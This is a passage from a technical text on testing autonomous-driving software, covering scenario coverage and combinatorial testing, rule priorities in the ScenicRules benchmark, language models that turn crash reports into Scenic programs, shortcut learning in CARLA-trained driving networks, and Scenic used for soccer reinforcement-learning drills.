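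The researchers also found that the 100 codes included every ego maneuver, every maneuver and position of the other vehicles, and every combination of another vehicle's position with its maneuver. Covering every combination is weak evidence for the method, because there are at most 30 combinations and 100 codes contain 200 vehicles. If the combinations were equally common, 100 codes drawn at random would include all 30 about 97% of the time. The maximum distance of 2 may be better evidence, but the researchers give no comparable figure for a random set.

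ScenicRules does not report coverage for any other pair of attributes, such as the ego vehicle's maneuver with another car's position, or the pedestrian's behavior with anything else. A left turn across the path of an oncoming car that goes straight combines the ego vehicle's maneuver with the other car's position and maneuver, and there are up to 150 such three-way combinations. A hundred scenarios with two cars each could in principle include them all, but nobody has published a count. The code does not include weather, time of day or speed, although the programs let speeds vary.

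### Nine runs instead of 81

Software testers have a more systematic way to cover combinations, called combinatorial testing. Rick Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), who have long promoted it, examined failures in several kinds of software and found that most involved only one or two parameters, and none more than six. If the same holds for the system under test, a tester can cover every pair or triple of values instead of every full combination.

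Four factors with three values each have 81 combinations. Nine runs are enough to include every pair of values:

| Run | Ego vehicle | Other car | Weather | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goes straight | ahead | clear | noon |
| 2 | goes straight | oncoming | rain | dusk |
| 3 | goes straight | from the side | fog | night |
| 4 | turns left | ahead | rain | night |
| 5 | turns left | oncoming | fog | noon |
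| 6 | turns left | from the side | clear | dusk |
| 7 | turns right | ahead | fog | dusk |
| 8 | turns right | oncoming | clear | night |
| 9 | turns right | from the side | rain | noon |

The six pairs of factors have nine combinations each, or 54 in all. Each run contains six of these combinations, so nine runs are just enough to include every combination once.

For any three of the factors, the table contains only nine of the 27 possible triples, so the runs can miss a fault that depends on three factors at once. For example, if a driver fails only when it turns left across an oncoming car in the rain, these nine runs will miss the fault, because the one left turn with an oncoming car takes place in fog. A tester who suspects such a fault has to cover all the triples, which takes at least 27 runs.

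### Covering every pair does not separate causes

Even when every pair has occurred, a tester may not know which factor caused the failures. Take three factors that are each either present or absent in a run. The other car flashes its indicator, it moves into the ego vehicle's lane, and it is raining. There are eight combinations, and these four runs, a half-fraction of the full factorial design, include every pair:

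| Run | Indicator | Moves over | Rain | Driver P | Driver Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | passes | passes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | fails | fails |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | fails | fails |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | passes | passes |

Driver P fails whenever it rains. Driver Q copes with rain but fails whenever another car's movement doesn't match its signal. If the tests always combine rain with a mismatched signal, the two drivers get identical results, and an engineer might spend months improving how Q drives in rain.

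In these four runs, it rains exactly when the indicator and the movement disagree. If we write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, the rain column is minus the product of the other two. The difference in failure rate between wet and dry runs therefore estimates

effect of rain − interaction of indicator and movement

and no analysis of these four runs can split the two terms. Statisticians call this aliasing. The same happens to the other factors, so the apparent effect of the indicator also contains the interaction of movement and rain.

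One more run, with rain and the other car neither signaling nor moving over, would distinguish P from Q, because P would fail and Q would pass. In general, the tester needs the other four combinations as well to separate all the effects.

The selection in *ScenicRules* makes such comparisons harder. As the algorithm adds codes, the largest distance to the nearest chosen code cannot grow, and it was still 2 at the end. Every code was therefore at least 2 away from all earlier choices when the algorithm added it, so no two codes within either set of 100 differ in only one element. This is good for variety, but it rules out the clearest test of a cause, which is to change one element and run the scenario again.

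A tester can add these comparisons afterward. A failing code with two vehicles and a pedestrian has at most 23 neighbors at distance 1. Running all of them would take less than four hours at 30 runs per code and 20 seconds per run, as in the benchmark's experiments.

### Nineteen rules in order of priority

Most tests in the earlier sections checked a single rule, such as a minimum distance. *ScenicRules* checks 19 rules from earlier work, including avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping to the speed limit, staying centered in the lane, making progress and driving smoothly. Each rule has a score for how badly a run breaks it. The collision score depends on the kinetic energy transferred, so a crash at 100 km/h counts as worse than a gentle bump.

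By default, the score for driving too close to another vehicle depends only on the worst moment of the run. The researchers also tried adding up every moment the vehicle was too close, which penalizes a driver who stays slightly too close for a long time.

Drivers sometimes have to break one rule to keep another, so the rules need an order of priority. Many benchmarks instead combine several measures into one weighted score. If a collision subtracts 10 points and every 100 meters of progress adds one, a driver could make up for a crash by driving a kilometer farther. A rulebook avoids this by ranking the rules, with ties allowed.

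Nineteen rules can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so the researchers sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups. Their baseline puts safety-critical rules first, then rules about the road, such as staying on the correct side, and puts progress and passenger comfort last. Users can reorder the groups for special cases, for example by putting progress above the road rules for an ambulance on an emergency call.

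The error value combines a run's rule violations into one number. Each rule has a weight of 2 to the power of m, where m is the number of rules with lower priority, and the error value is the sum of the weights of the broken rules. The researchers' example has four rules. "No collision" has the highest priority, with three rules below it, so its weight is 2³ = 8. The next rule has two below it, so its weight is 2² = 4. The last two, one of which is the clearance on the car's right side, share the lowest priority and have a weight of 2⁰ = 1 each. A run with a collision and too little clearance on the right has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9.

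Breaking the three lower rules together gives an error value of only 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, less than that of a collision alone. Using powers of two guarantees that, in any rulebook, the weights of all the rules below a given one add up to less than its own weight. But the error value does not reflect how badly a run broke each rule, so the gentle bump and the high-speed crash again count the same.

### Agreement with human judgment

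ScenicRules checks the order of its rules using the Reasonable Crowd, a public dataset in which people compared pairs of possible trajectories for the same traffic situation. For one pair, eight people preferred the first trajectory and two preferred the second. The dataset has 92 situations, and a statistical model estimates the majority preference for each pair.

The baseline rulebook picked the same trajectory as the majority of annotators in 80.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A random forest, a machine-learning model an earlier team had trained on this dataset, reached 82.3%, and logistic regression reached 79.1%. Given spreads of about 2 points, the three scores are practically equal, but the rulebook needed no training data. Individual annotators typically agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so a much higher score would be hard to achieve. The test left out progress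 and comfort, so it did not evaluate four of the 19 rules.

Agreement rose to 86.0% when the researchers chose the best order of groups separately for each situation. The safety-critical group always stayed at the top, which left 24 possible orders for the other four groups. The researchers seem to have scored the result on the same human choices they used to pick the orders, so part of the gain may not carry over to new situations.

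One disagreement concerned pedestrians who walk close to the car. The baseline rulebook ranked changing lanes above keeping course because it leaves more room. Most people preferred the car to keep its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. None of the 19 rules accounts for who created the danger, and adaptive stress testing had the same difficulty with collisions.

### Two drivers on 227 programs

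The researchers then tested two drivers in the MetaDrive simulator. The rule-based driver follows a given path with a hand-written controller. The learned driver is a policy that comes with MetaDrive and was trained with reinforcement learning. For each program, VerifAI's bandit sampler picked 30 sets of parameter values, guided by the rulebook's evaluation of each run. At about 20 seconds per run, testing one driver takes about 38 hours.

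| Programs | Driver | Average error value | Runs that broke at least one rule | Rules broken at least once | Different sets of broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vehicles only | rule-based | 0.127 | 76.6% | 13 of 14 | 168 |
| Ordinary, vehicles only | learned | 0.134 | 96.9% | 14 of 14 | 205 |
| Ordinary, with pedestrians | rule-based | 0.124 | 86.4% | 18 of 19 | 291 |
| Ordinary, with pedestrians | learned | 0.161 | 97.7% | 19 of 19 | 350 |
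| Near-accident, vehicles only | rule-based | 0.470 | 99.3% | 13 of 14 | 144 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | learned | 0.252 | 96.5% | 14 of 14 | 100 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | rule-based | 0.265 | 98.0% | 18 of 19 | 32 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | learned | 0.105 | 92.7% | 19 of 19 | 40 |

The table scales the error value so that 1 means the driver broke every rule. Five of the rules apply only to pedestrians and cyclists, which leaves 14 for programs without either.

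The share of runs with a violation is close to 100% almost everywhere and counts an abrupt steering movement as much as a fatal crash, so the error value is more informative. In ordinary traffic without pedestrians, the two drivers have similar error values. In near-accidents, the rule-based driver's error value is about twice the other driver's or more, possibly because it follows a fixed path and copes badly when something suddenly blocks it.

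The two drivers did not face the same runs, though, because the sampler adapts to each driver's results. A fair comparison would replay one fixed set of parameter values with both. There was also no reference driver to show which near-accidents were avoidable, so part of the 0.470 may come from situations that no driver could have handled safely.

### When a broken rule reveals a priority

*ScenicRules* opens with two real cases. In Austin, a scooter rider fell into the road in front of a Waymo car, which swerved into the next lane and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. The researchers conclude that the car prioritized avoiding a collision over keeping its lane. In the other, a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as prioritizing comfort over staying on the correct side of the road.

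The first conclusion is easier to accept than the second. The Tesla could perhaps have slowed down and driven through the puddle, satisfying both rules. Its software may also have classified the puddle as an obstacle, in which case it was acting to avoid a collision.

A violation tells us about a driver's priorities only if the rules really conflicted and the driver could have broken either one. The benchmark's own runs show why this matters. In one program, the ego vehicle goes straight through an intersection while an oncoming car turns left in front of it. In one run, the ego vehicle failed to yield and crashed. In another, it swerved off the road and avoided the crash. What the crash means depends on what else the ego vehicle could have done:

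| Could it have braked in time? | Could it have swerved clear? | What the crash shows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | A fault, since braking would have kept both rules |
| No | No | Nothing about priorities, since the crash was unavoidable |
| No | Yes | Possibly that it ranks staying in its lane above avoiding a crash |

Even the last row is ambiguous, because the driver may not have detected the other car. The two runs also had different parameter values, so swerving may have been possible in only one of them.

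A tester can check which options are available with two scripted drivers, one that brakes as hard as it can and one that swerves. If the first crashes and the second doesn't, the rules conflict, and either braking or swerving is possible. The tester then runs the system under test with the same parameter values and gives it the other car's true position, so that it can't overlook the danger. A learned driver contains no list of priorities to look up, but if it swerves in nearly all such conflicts, "avoiding a crash comes first" is a fair description of its behavior in the situations tested.

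The human comparisons meet this condition better than the tests of the two drivers. People comparing trajectories in the Reasonable Crowd could choose between two feasible options, whereas the falsification table lists only what each driver did.

How a rule is defined also affects which priority seems to explain a choice. The researchers first used the ego vehicle's future path to decide whether another vehicle was in front of it or beside it, then used the direction the ego vehicle was pointing instead. This changed the rulebook's choice in only 23 pairs of trajectories, but it changed which rule decided the choice in 251. Two testers using different definitions could therefore agree on nearly every choice while attributing some of those choices to different rules.

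### From collision reports to Scenic programs

The 27 near-accident programs come from collision reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles publishes about autonomous cars. The researchers summarized each report in one paragraph and gave the summary to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. The prompt explains the sections of a Scenic program, lists the behaviors and position phrases the model may use, and includes three descriptions with finished programs. The model wrote each program in about 30 seconds. The researchers say most needed only minor corrections by hand, mainly where positions or behaviors were complicated.

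Other groups have measured how well this works, and they split the work differently between the model and ordinary software. *ScenicNL* (Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues, 2024) used the same Californian reports. Its system chains several prompts and feeds error messages from Scenic's compiler back to the model so that it can repair its program.

*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a program piece by piece. The model starts with the map and weather, then adds the positions, the ego vehicle, the other road users one at a time, and finally the restrictions. For each piece, the system looks up similar code and passages from the Scenic manual, and shows the model all the code written so far so that the new piece fits the earlier ones.

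In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026), a language model reads a crash report and its sketch and fills in a form with the weather, the road type, the vehicles and the traffic rule that someone broke. A fixed template then turns the form into a program, so the model doesn't write any Scenic code.

*Txt2Sce* (2025) produces OpenSCENARIO XML files instead of Scenic programs. Ji, Feng and colleagues started with 387 Californian reports, removed rear-end collisions, grouped similar cases among the remaining 180, and kept 33.

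### Compiling, running and matching the report

A generated program can fail at three stages. It may break the rules of the language and fail to compile. It may compile but produce no simulation, for example because it requires a junction that the chosen map doesn't have, so Scenic rejects every scene. Or it may run but simulate something other than what the report describes.

Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *David vs. Goliath*, tested 13 language models on 30 written descriptions. These are results for six of them, each with the prompt that suited it best:

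| Model | Compiled | Produced a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | 27 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 26 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion parameters | 25 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| GPT-5 | 23 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

The smallest model in the table did best by both counts, but its simulations often left out key elements of the description or added things that weren't in it. Eleven researchers from the automotive field rated the simulations of five models. GPT-4o came first with 52.8 points out of 100, while the hand-written reference programs scored 93.8. The score apparently counts a program that didn't run as zero. If so, the GPT-4o programs that did run averaged about 79, and most of the gap between GPT-4o and the reference programs came from programs that didn't run. The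 five models' combined score fell from 67% of the maximum on easy descriptions to 24% on hard ones.

Compiling is also a weak test because, as Bauerfeind and colleagues point out, a file containing only comments compiles. Across the models, the share of programs that produced a simulation was the worst predictor of the experts' ratings among the measures they tried. The best single predictor was how few characters must change to turn the program into the reference.

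When the prompt contained no worked examples, none of GPT-4o's 30 programs compiled. With three examples similar to the description, 20 compiled, and adding Scenic documentation and step-by-step instructions raised the number to 26.

Bauerfeind and colleagues also cite earlier results. Elmaaroufi and colleagues reported that 90% of their programs were syntactically correct. When Xu later applied the same method to 100 American crash cases, about 80% of the programs compiled. Xu then trained a small model for the task, and 99.9% of its programs compiled but only 58.7% produced a simulation. This gap suggests that learning Scenic's grammar is much easier than learning which scenes are possible.

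The figures also depend heavily on which descriptions are used. Gao and colleagues collected 123, mostly from US crash statistics and UN regulations, including 12 from Regulation 157. Their method produced 94 programs that compiled (76%) and reached 58% on a stricter overall score. When a model wrote the whole program in one pass using retrieved material, only 20 compiled (16%). Bauerfeind and colleagues had used a similar approach, and at least 40% of the programs compiled for 12 of their 13 models. But their test descriptions came from the same collection as the examples in the prompts, which probably made the task easier.

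The two systems that leave less to the model match the reports better. Safa and colleagues compared the model's forms with forms filled in by people for 50 crashes. The model got all the weather and road entries right, along with 98% of the traffic-rule entries and 97% of the vehicle entries. The remaining errors came mostly from vague legal wording and ambiguous arrows in police sketches. In Ji and colleagues' study, the model correctly identified the other road users' positions in 87.8% of cases and their sequence of actions in 90.2%. The researchers corrected these errors by hand before generating the files. All 33 scenarios then ran, and 31 matched their reports. In the remaining two, the other vehicle's timing was wrong.

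### What happens after the first program

Ji and colleagues expanded their 33 scenarios into 4,373 by adding elements such as rain, a second vehicle or an obstacle one at a time. A tester can therefore compare Autoware's behavior before and after a single addition, which the 100 most different codes in *ScenicRules* don't allow. Collisions were more than three times as frequent with two other road users as with one, but this comparison pools many different scenarios, so other differences among them may explain part of the increase.

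A program can also build the failure into the test. Safa and colleagues report that their scenarios, with Autoware as the driver, reliably reproduced the violations in the original crash reports. One crash happened because a car's brakes failed, and the reconstruction forces the car into the intersection. A violation in such a run reproduces the crash but is not evidence against the driving software.

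Crash reports leave out many details, which the systems fill in with default values. If a report doesn't give a speed, Safa and colleagues use 10 m/s, which the template turns into a range. If the report doesn't say where the other vehicle came from, their system has that vehicle approach from the opposite direction, because they consider that the most dangerous case. If a description doesn't give a place or weather, *Chat2Scenic* uses a clear noon in one particular CARLA town.

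These defaults can make factors correlated, as a `require` statement can in Scenic. If reports of night-time crashes usually mention the weather and reports of daytime crashes usually don't, rain will occur almost only at night in the finished programs. A tester can avoid this by drawing each missing value at random and recording which values came from the report.

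## Shortcuts in drivers trained in CARLA

Researchers have found several shortcuts like the one with the indicator and the lane change in neural networks trained to drive in CARLA.

Most of the networks in this section learned by imitation, also called behavior cloning. A rule-based program, the expert, drives through CARLA with access to the true position of every road user. The network then learns to reproduce the expert's driving from camera images and other sensor data.

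### Cars that stop and never restart

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained a network to drive from one camera image, the car's current speed, and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection." In some test drives, the car stopped and stayed still until time ran out, which the researchers call the inertia problem.

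They trace it to the training data. CARLA saved ten frames per second, so a car that waits 20 seconds at a red light produces about 200 frames at zero speed, and the expert presses the throttle only in the last one. A network that learned "at zero speed, don't accelerate" would be right in 99.5% of those frames without using the traffic light. Removing speed from the network's input is not an easy fix, because a single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving.

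More data of the same kind made the problem worse, but only when both the town and the weather were absent from the training data. In those conditions, on streets without traffic, a car trained on 10 hours of data reached its goal in 91% of drives and ran out of time in 4%. With 100 hours, it reached its goal in 55% and ran out of time in 42%. In the new town with familiar weather, however, the share of timeouts fell from 13% to 8%. When both were new, the network trained on 100 hours also drove through 78% of red lights, compared with 64% for the other, so it evidently did not stand still more often because it had learned to obey traffic lights.

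To fix this, Codevilla and colleagues made the network also predict the car's speed from the image, which pushes it to use visual signs of motion such as free space ahead. In the new town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly. A tester could show the network the same image of a green light twice, once with a speed reading of 0 km/h and once with 20 km/h. If the network pressed the throttle only in the second case, the speed reading would be the cause.

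### The brake light on the dashboard

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain the general problem with a simple example. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but the images for one include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. That network can learn to brake when the light is on. It matches the recordings well, but on the road nothing turns the light on, so it doesn't brake for pedestrians. The other network, which never sees the dashboard, has to look at the road and drives well. Having more information therefore makes the first network worse.

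As with the indicator, more recordings of the same kind don't reveal the mistake. The correlation stops holding only when the network drives, because its actions then determine what it sees next.

De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in Grand Theft Auto V that fits this pattern. A network that also received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one without them, but needed more than twice as many interventions when it drove. Past positions help with prediction because they show what the driver was just doing, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, where a network repeats the previous action instead of responding to the road.

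The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose has two stages. They first describe each situation by a list of n variables, and train a single network on every way of hiding some of them. If X is the list and G is a list of ones and zeros that says which variables are visible, the network computes

action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item, so that a zero hides a variable. The network also receives G, so it can tell a hidden variable from one whose value is zero. This yields 2ⁿ drivers in one network, each relying on different variables.

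The second stage runs the drivers to find out which one relies on the right variables. The researchers pick a G, run the driver it defines, and record its total reward. After each run, they fit a linear regression that weights each variable by how well the drivers that used it did, and they use those weights to choose later values of G. The regression ignores interactions between variables, but it makes the search feasible. The video game Pong, with 30 variables, has about a billion possible choices of G.

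In two simple control tasks, this method found the true causes within tens of runs. In Pong, the researchers displayed the previous action as a digit on the screen, and the method correctly treated the digit as irrelevant and the ball and paddles as causes. An alternative version, which asks an expert what to do in situations where the drivers disagree, did not work on the video games.

The method needs separate variables, which a camera image doesn't provide, so the researchers first had to train another network to compress each image into a short list of variables. They tested the method only on simple tasks to which they had added a misleading variable. The method also requires letting models that drive badly control the car, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

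### Steering toward the next navigation point

By 2023, networks trained by imitation in CARLA completed most of their routes, and *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) examines why. A network that has seen only good driving should drift a little, reach an unfamiliar position, and drift further. Earlier researchers had countered this with training images from a shifted or rotated camera, which teach a network to steer back. The best systems of 2023 rarely strayed from their routes even without such images.

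All of these drivers received navigation points, which are map positions in the center of the lane, about 30 meters apart on average. The older alternative was a command such as "turn right," which contains no positions. Jaeger and colleagues trained TransFuser, a driver that combines camera images with laser scans, with each type of input. With commands, it completed 56% of its route on average and strayed from it 0.86 times per kilometer. With navigation points, it completed 84% and never strayed.

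To see how the navigation points helped, the researchers forced the car out of its lane and looked at the path the network planned next. The path led toward the nearest point. The expert's path in the training data always passes through these points, so following the lane and heading for the point are confounded. A network that learned to head for the points would correct its steering errors at each one.

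A driver that followed the lane would also steer back after such a push, so this test alone doesn't show whether a driver is following the lane or steering toward the point. Bends show the difference, because a point beyond a bend lies in a different direction from the road. On bends, TransFuser and another driver, TCP, planned paths that cut the corner and led into the oncoming lane. TransFuser also draws a map of the road as a side task, and in the example shown, that map was quite accurate. The network therefore had the information it needed to follow the road, but it steered toward the point anyway.

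The researchers suspected the step in which TransFuser averages its features over the whole scene, which discards their positions. They replaced it with a transformer decoder, which keeps the positions, and then added images from a shifted camera. The driving score in the table is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction. Each figure is an average over three trained networks, shown with the spread between them.

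| Version of TransFuser | Driving score | Route completed | Collisions with fixed objects per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 32 ± 8 | 56% | – |
| Commands, shifted images | 35 ± 3 | 54% | – |
| Navigation points | 39 ± 9 | 84% | 1.04 |
| Navigation points, new decoder | 43 ± 6 | 93% | 0.55 |
| Navigation points, new decoder, shifted images | 49 ± 8 | 90% | 0.10 |

The gains in driving score from the last two changes could be chance, since each row has only three networks and the spreads are so wide. The tenfold fall in collisions is more convincing, because the fixed objects in these tests, such as poles, stood only outside the lanes, so a car that hit one had left its lane.

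The researchers made further changes, including adding training data and predicting speed separately, to build TransFuser++. It scored 70 on the same test routes, while the expert scored 94. Much of the gain over the original score of 39 came from changes unrelated to the shortcut.

### Why the shortcut survived

In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found that TransFuser++ still relied too much on navigation points. When a point lay in the next lane, the car steered toward it regardless of other traffic. When a point lay behind the car, as can happen in a roundabout, the planned path became incoherent. These failures occurred in clear weather on open roads, so poor visibility did not cause them.

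They blame two things besides the averaging step. A single point doesn't tell the network how to get through a maneuver with several stages, so driving straight at it is a convenient rule. The network also received the point very late, in a small component that refined the finished path and could hardly weigh the point against the scene. The researchers removed that component and fed in the point with the scene features, then supplied three points (the previous, current and next) instead of one.

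They also changed the expert. The old expert braked for road users that the network's sensors could not detect, such as a pedestrian behind the car. Such braking has no cause in the sensor data, so the network can only learn to associate it with something else in the picture. The new expert ignores what the sensors cannot detect, and slows down at night and in heavy rain.

| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
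|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ with the old expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| With the new expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Late component removed | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three navigation points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

The columns give driving scores on two sets of CARLA routes. After the repair, the cars strayed from the route more often, because the shortcut had been bringing them back to the next point after an error. A tester who looked only at route deviations would have judged the repaired network worse.

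### Bench2Drive and longer routes

Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 meters, five for each of 44 traffic situations. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) compares it with Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of about 1.5 km and simpler situations, and with CARLA's official validation routes, which average 12.4 km. Besides the driving score, Bench2Drive reports a success rate, the share of routes that the car finishes in time without breaking a traffic rule.

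After training on a larger dataset, TransFuser v6, the network from *LEAD*, reached a driving score of 95 on Bench2Drive in December 2025, 8 points above the previous record. A rule-based expert that knows every object's position scores 97, leaving little room for improvement. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey from September 2026, lists scores of about 65 to 79 for drivers that use language models.

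The same driver gets a much lower score on longer routes, partly because penalties multiply. Suppose a car commits infractions at random, one every 400 meters on average, and each multiplies its score by 0.7. If it finishes every route, it will average about 89 on routes of 150 meters and about 22 on routes of 2 km. A score of 95 on Bench2Drive therefore doesn't mean a car could drive across a city without trouble.

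A high score on Bench2Drive may also reflect memorization, because researchers usually train their networks on the same kinds of situations that the benchmark tests, with the same few models of cones, signs and vehicles.

### Pairs of routes that differ in one thing

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, test for shortcuts with 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation or an empty road. The other has the same road, starting points and traffic, with one change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that real driving records only one outcome per episode, so it can't provide such pairs.

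The table gives the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, which is low if either is low. Each driver drove every route three times.

| Driver | Unchanged routes | Changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 86.4 | 64.8 | −25.0% |
| SimLingo | 80.9 | 62.2 | −23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | 80.8 | 67.5 | −16.5% |
| HiP-AD | 72.4 | 61.5 | −15.1% |
| Orion | 52.5 | 48.5 | −7.7% |
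| UniAD | 41.2 | 33.9 | −17.6% |
| TCP | 30.3 | 27.5 | −9.1% |
| Rule-based expert | 96.3 | 94.6 | −1.7% |

SimLingo, which builds on a language model, and TransFuser++ are practically tied on the unchanged routes, but SimLingo's performance drops more when the routes are changed. PlanT 2.0 is the best learned driver on the unchanged routes but falls behind TransFuser++ on the changed ones. Its failures there can't come from poor vision, because it receives the exact positions of all objects instead of images.

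Pairing also makes the comparison more precise, because a difficult junction lowers both scores in a pair. If route scores have a standard deviation of 30 points and a correlation of 0.7 between twins, the average difference over 100 pairs has a standard error of about 2.3 points, compared with about 4.2 for two unrelated sets of 100 routes.

The relative change is hard to interpret without the first column, since a driver that scores poorly has few points to lose. On obstacles that the car has to steer around, UniAD's score rose by 84% on the changed routes, but only from about 7 to 13 points.

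Averaging over all the changes would hide the most useful result. These are the average losses of the four best learned drivers, by type of change:

| Type of change | Example | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The car has to do something new | Trucks or hay bales block the whole road | 53.6% |
| An unfamiliar obstacle to steer around | A construction site without its warning sign | 33.6% |
| An unfamiliar reason to brake | An animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
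| An irrelevant object | A construction site in the opposite lane | 4.4% |

Other researchers have since adopted the method. *BLUE* (2026) tests a new driver on the same pairs. *ICR-Drive* (2026) keeps the route, weather, traffic and random seed fixed and changes only the wording of the instruction that a language-driven car receives.

### Wrong cue or missing skill

The clearest evidence of a shortcut comes from tests of PlanT 2.0 at construction sites. CARLA's standard site blocks the lane with a large warning sign and traffic cones. Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones but left the sign in the lane, and they also placed a whole site in the lane next to the car's.

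| | Site with cones | No cones |
|---|---|---|
| Lane blocked | Drives around it (score 100) | Fails (score 0) |
| Lane free | Swerves anyway | Drives on |

This is the same kind of test as the one with the indicator and the lane change. PlanT 2.0 responds to the cones, whether or not they are in its way. It can drive around an obstacle when the cones are there, so it fails without them because it relies on the wrong cue. The score of 0 probably comes from very few routes, though, since 100 pairs across 17 kinds of change average about six each.

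TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 when the researchers removed the main warning sign. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because TransFuser++ already failed most of the time with the sign in place.

A drop in performance is harder to interpret when the unchanged twin is an empty road. In one kind of test, a wall, usually printed with a photograph of a road, blocks the road for 60 seconds, and the car has to wait. All four of the best drivers fell from about 100 to 0. But their success on the twin shows only that they can follow a road. The training data contained only obstacles that a car could get past, so these drivers may never have learned to wait when the road is blocked. The printed road could also have misled the cameras, but TransFuser++ failed too, and it has a laser scanner that measures distance.

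Adding a third route to each pair, where a familiar object such as a broken-down car blocks the road and the driver has to wait, would help separate the explanations. A driver that waits there but runs into hay bales has the skill but relies on the wrong cue. One that hits both probably lacks the skill or doesn't connect it with blocked roads. In one of the blocked-road tests, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead and still planned to drive at full speed, which fits the second case.

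SimLingo did especially badly when pedestrians walked along the lane in front of it. It collided in 87% of these runs, and its score fell from 98.5 to 19.7. It can also describe its driving in words, and it often reported following a car or cyclist that wasn't there. This may be a language shortcut, since its training descriptions mention cars and cyclists ahead far more naturally than walking groups. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) says it is still unclear whether language models improve driving through causal reasoning or through shortcuts of this kind.

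Some drops in performance have neither explanation. When stop signs had stickers or snow on them, the share of runs in which SimLingo committed a stop violation rose from 6% to 33%. It still recognized the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as a violation.

A driver whose score doesn't drop isn't necessarily using the right cue either. When a parked car stood at an unusual angle, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often detected it as if it stood at the usual angle, but sometimes got past it anyway. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% slower near irrelevant objects, although their scores there stayed high.

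The rule-based expert in the first table is a reference agent, and its success shows that the changed routes can be driven. But the researchers extended it specifically to handle these situations, and it knows the position of every object, so its success can't show that a driver with one camera could have recognized a wall painted to look like a road.

### Erasing a pedestrian from a real image

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took real camera images of 246 scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path and erased the pedestrian from a copy of each image. They then compared the paths that six trained drivers planned for the two versions. They also varied the speed given to the drivers as input, so that more of the planned paths would lead toward the pedestrian.

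In 787 cases, the path planned with the pedestrian removed came within a meter of where that person would be. When the pedestrian was restored, the driver planned a clearly safer path in only 15 of those cases (1.9%). SimLingo, which had trained only in CARLA, moved its path toward the pedestrian 32 times and away 13 times, though the switch to real images may explain part of this.

One driver, DiffusionDrive, typically planned to cover only half the distance the human driver covered. Such a driver can do well on a safety score because it doesn't get far enough to hit anyone, but comparing its plans with and without the pedestrian reveals the problem. The test is limited because the drivers only planned the next 2.5 seconds and never drove, so a car that ignored the pedestrian in one frame might still have braked in a later one.

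The researchers also darkened each image to look like night, which they assumed should not affect the planned path. In most scenes, this changed the path more than erasing the pedestrian did. They interpret this as a fault, but the expert in *LEAD* deliberately slows down at night, so a driver that plans a shorter path in the dark may be responding to a sensible cue.

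## Scenario programs for agents that do not drive

Nothing in Scenic's grammar is specific to cars. With a new library of objects and actions, a program can place soccer players on a field instead of parked cars along a curb. *Programmatic Modeling and Generation of Real-Time Strategic Soccer Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Azad, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presents such a library for Google Research Football, a soccer simulator in which researchers train agents by reinforcement learning.

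### Soccer drills with random starting positions

In the simulator's own scenario files, every player starts at a fixed coordinate. A Scenic program gives each player a starting region instead and can also control what the other players do. In one program, an attacking midfielder starts somewhere on the arc at the edge of the penalty area, with a teammate 5 to 10 meters ahead of him and a defender 3 to 5 meters to the teammate's left. The midfielder waits for the ball and then shoots, unless an opponent comes within 5 meters, in which case he dribbles away in a zigzag.

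Azad and colleagues wrote 13 short drills, nine for defense and four for attack. A drill usually ends when a team scores, the ball goes out or possession changes, so the goal difference lies between −1 and +1. A good attacking agent should come close to +1 and a good defending agent close to 0. They trained agents for five million time steps per drill and repeated this ten times. The agents reached a goal difference of about 0.5 in an easy crossing drill and learned almost nothing in a hard one.

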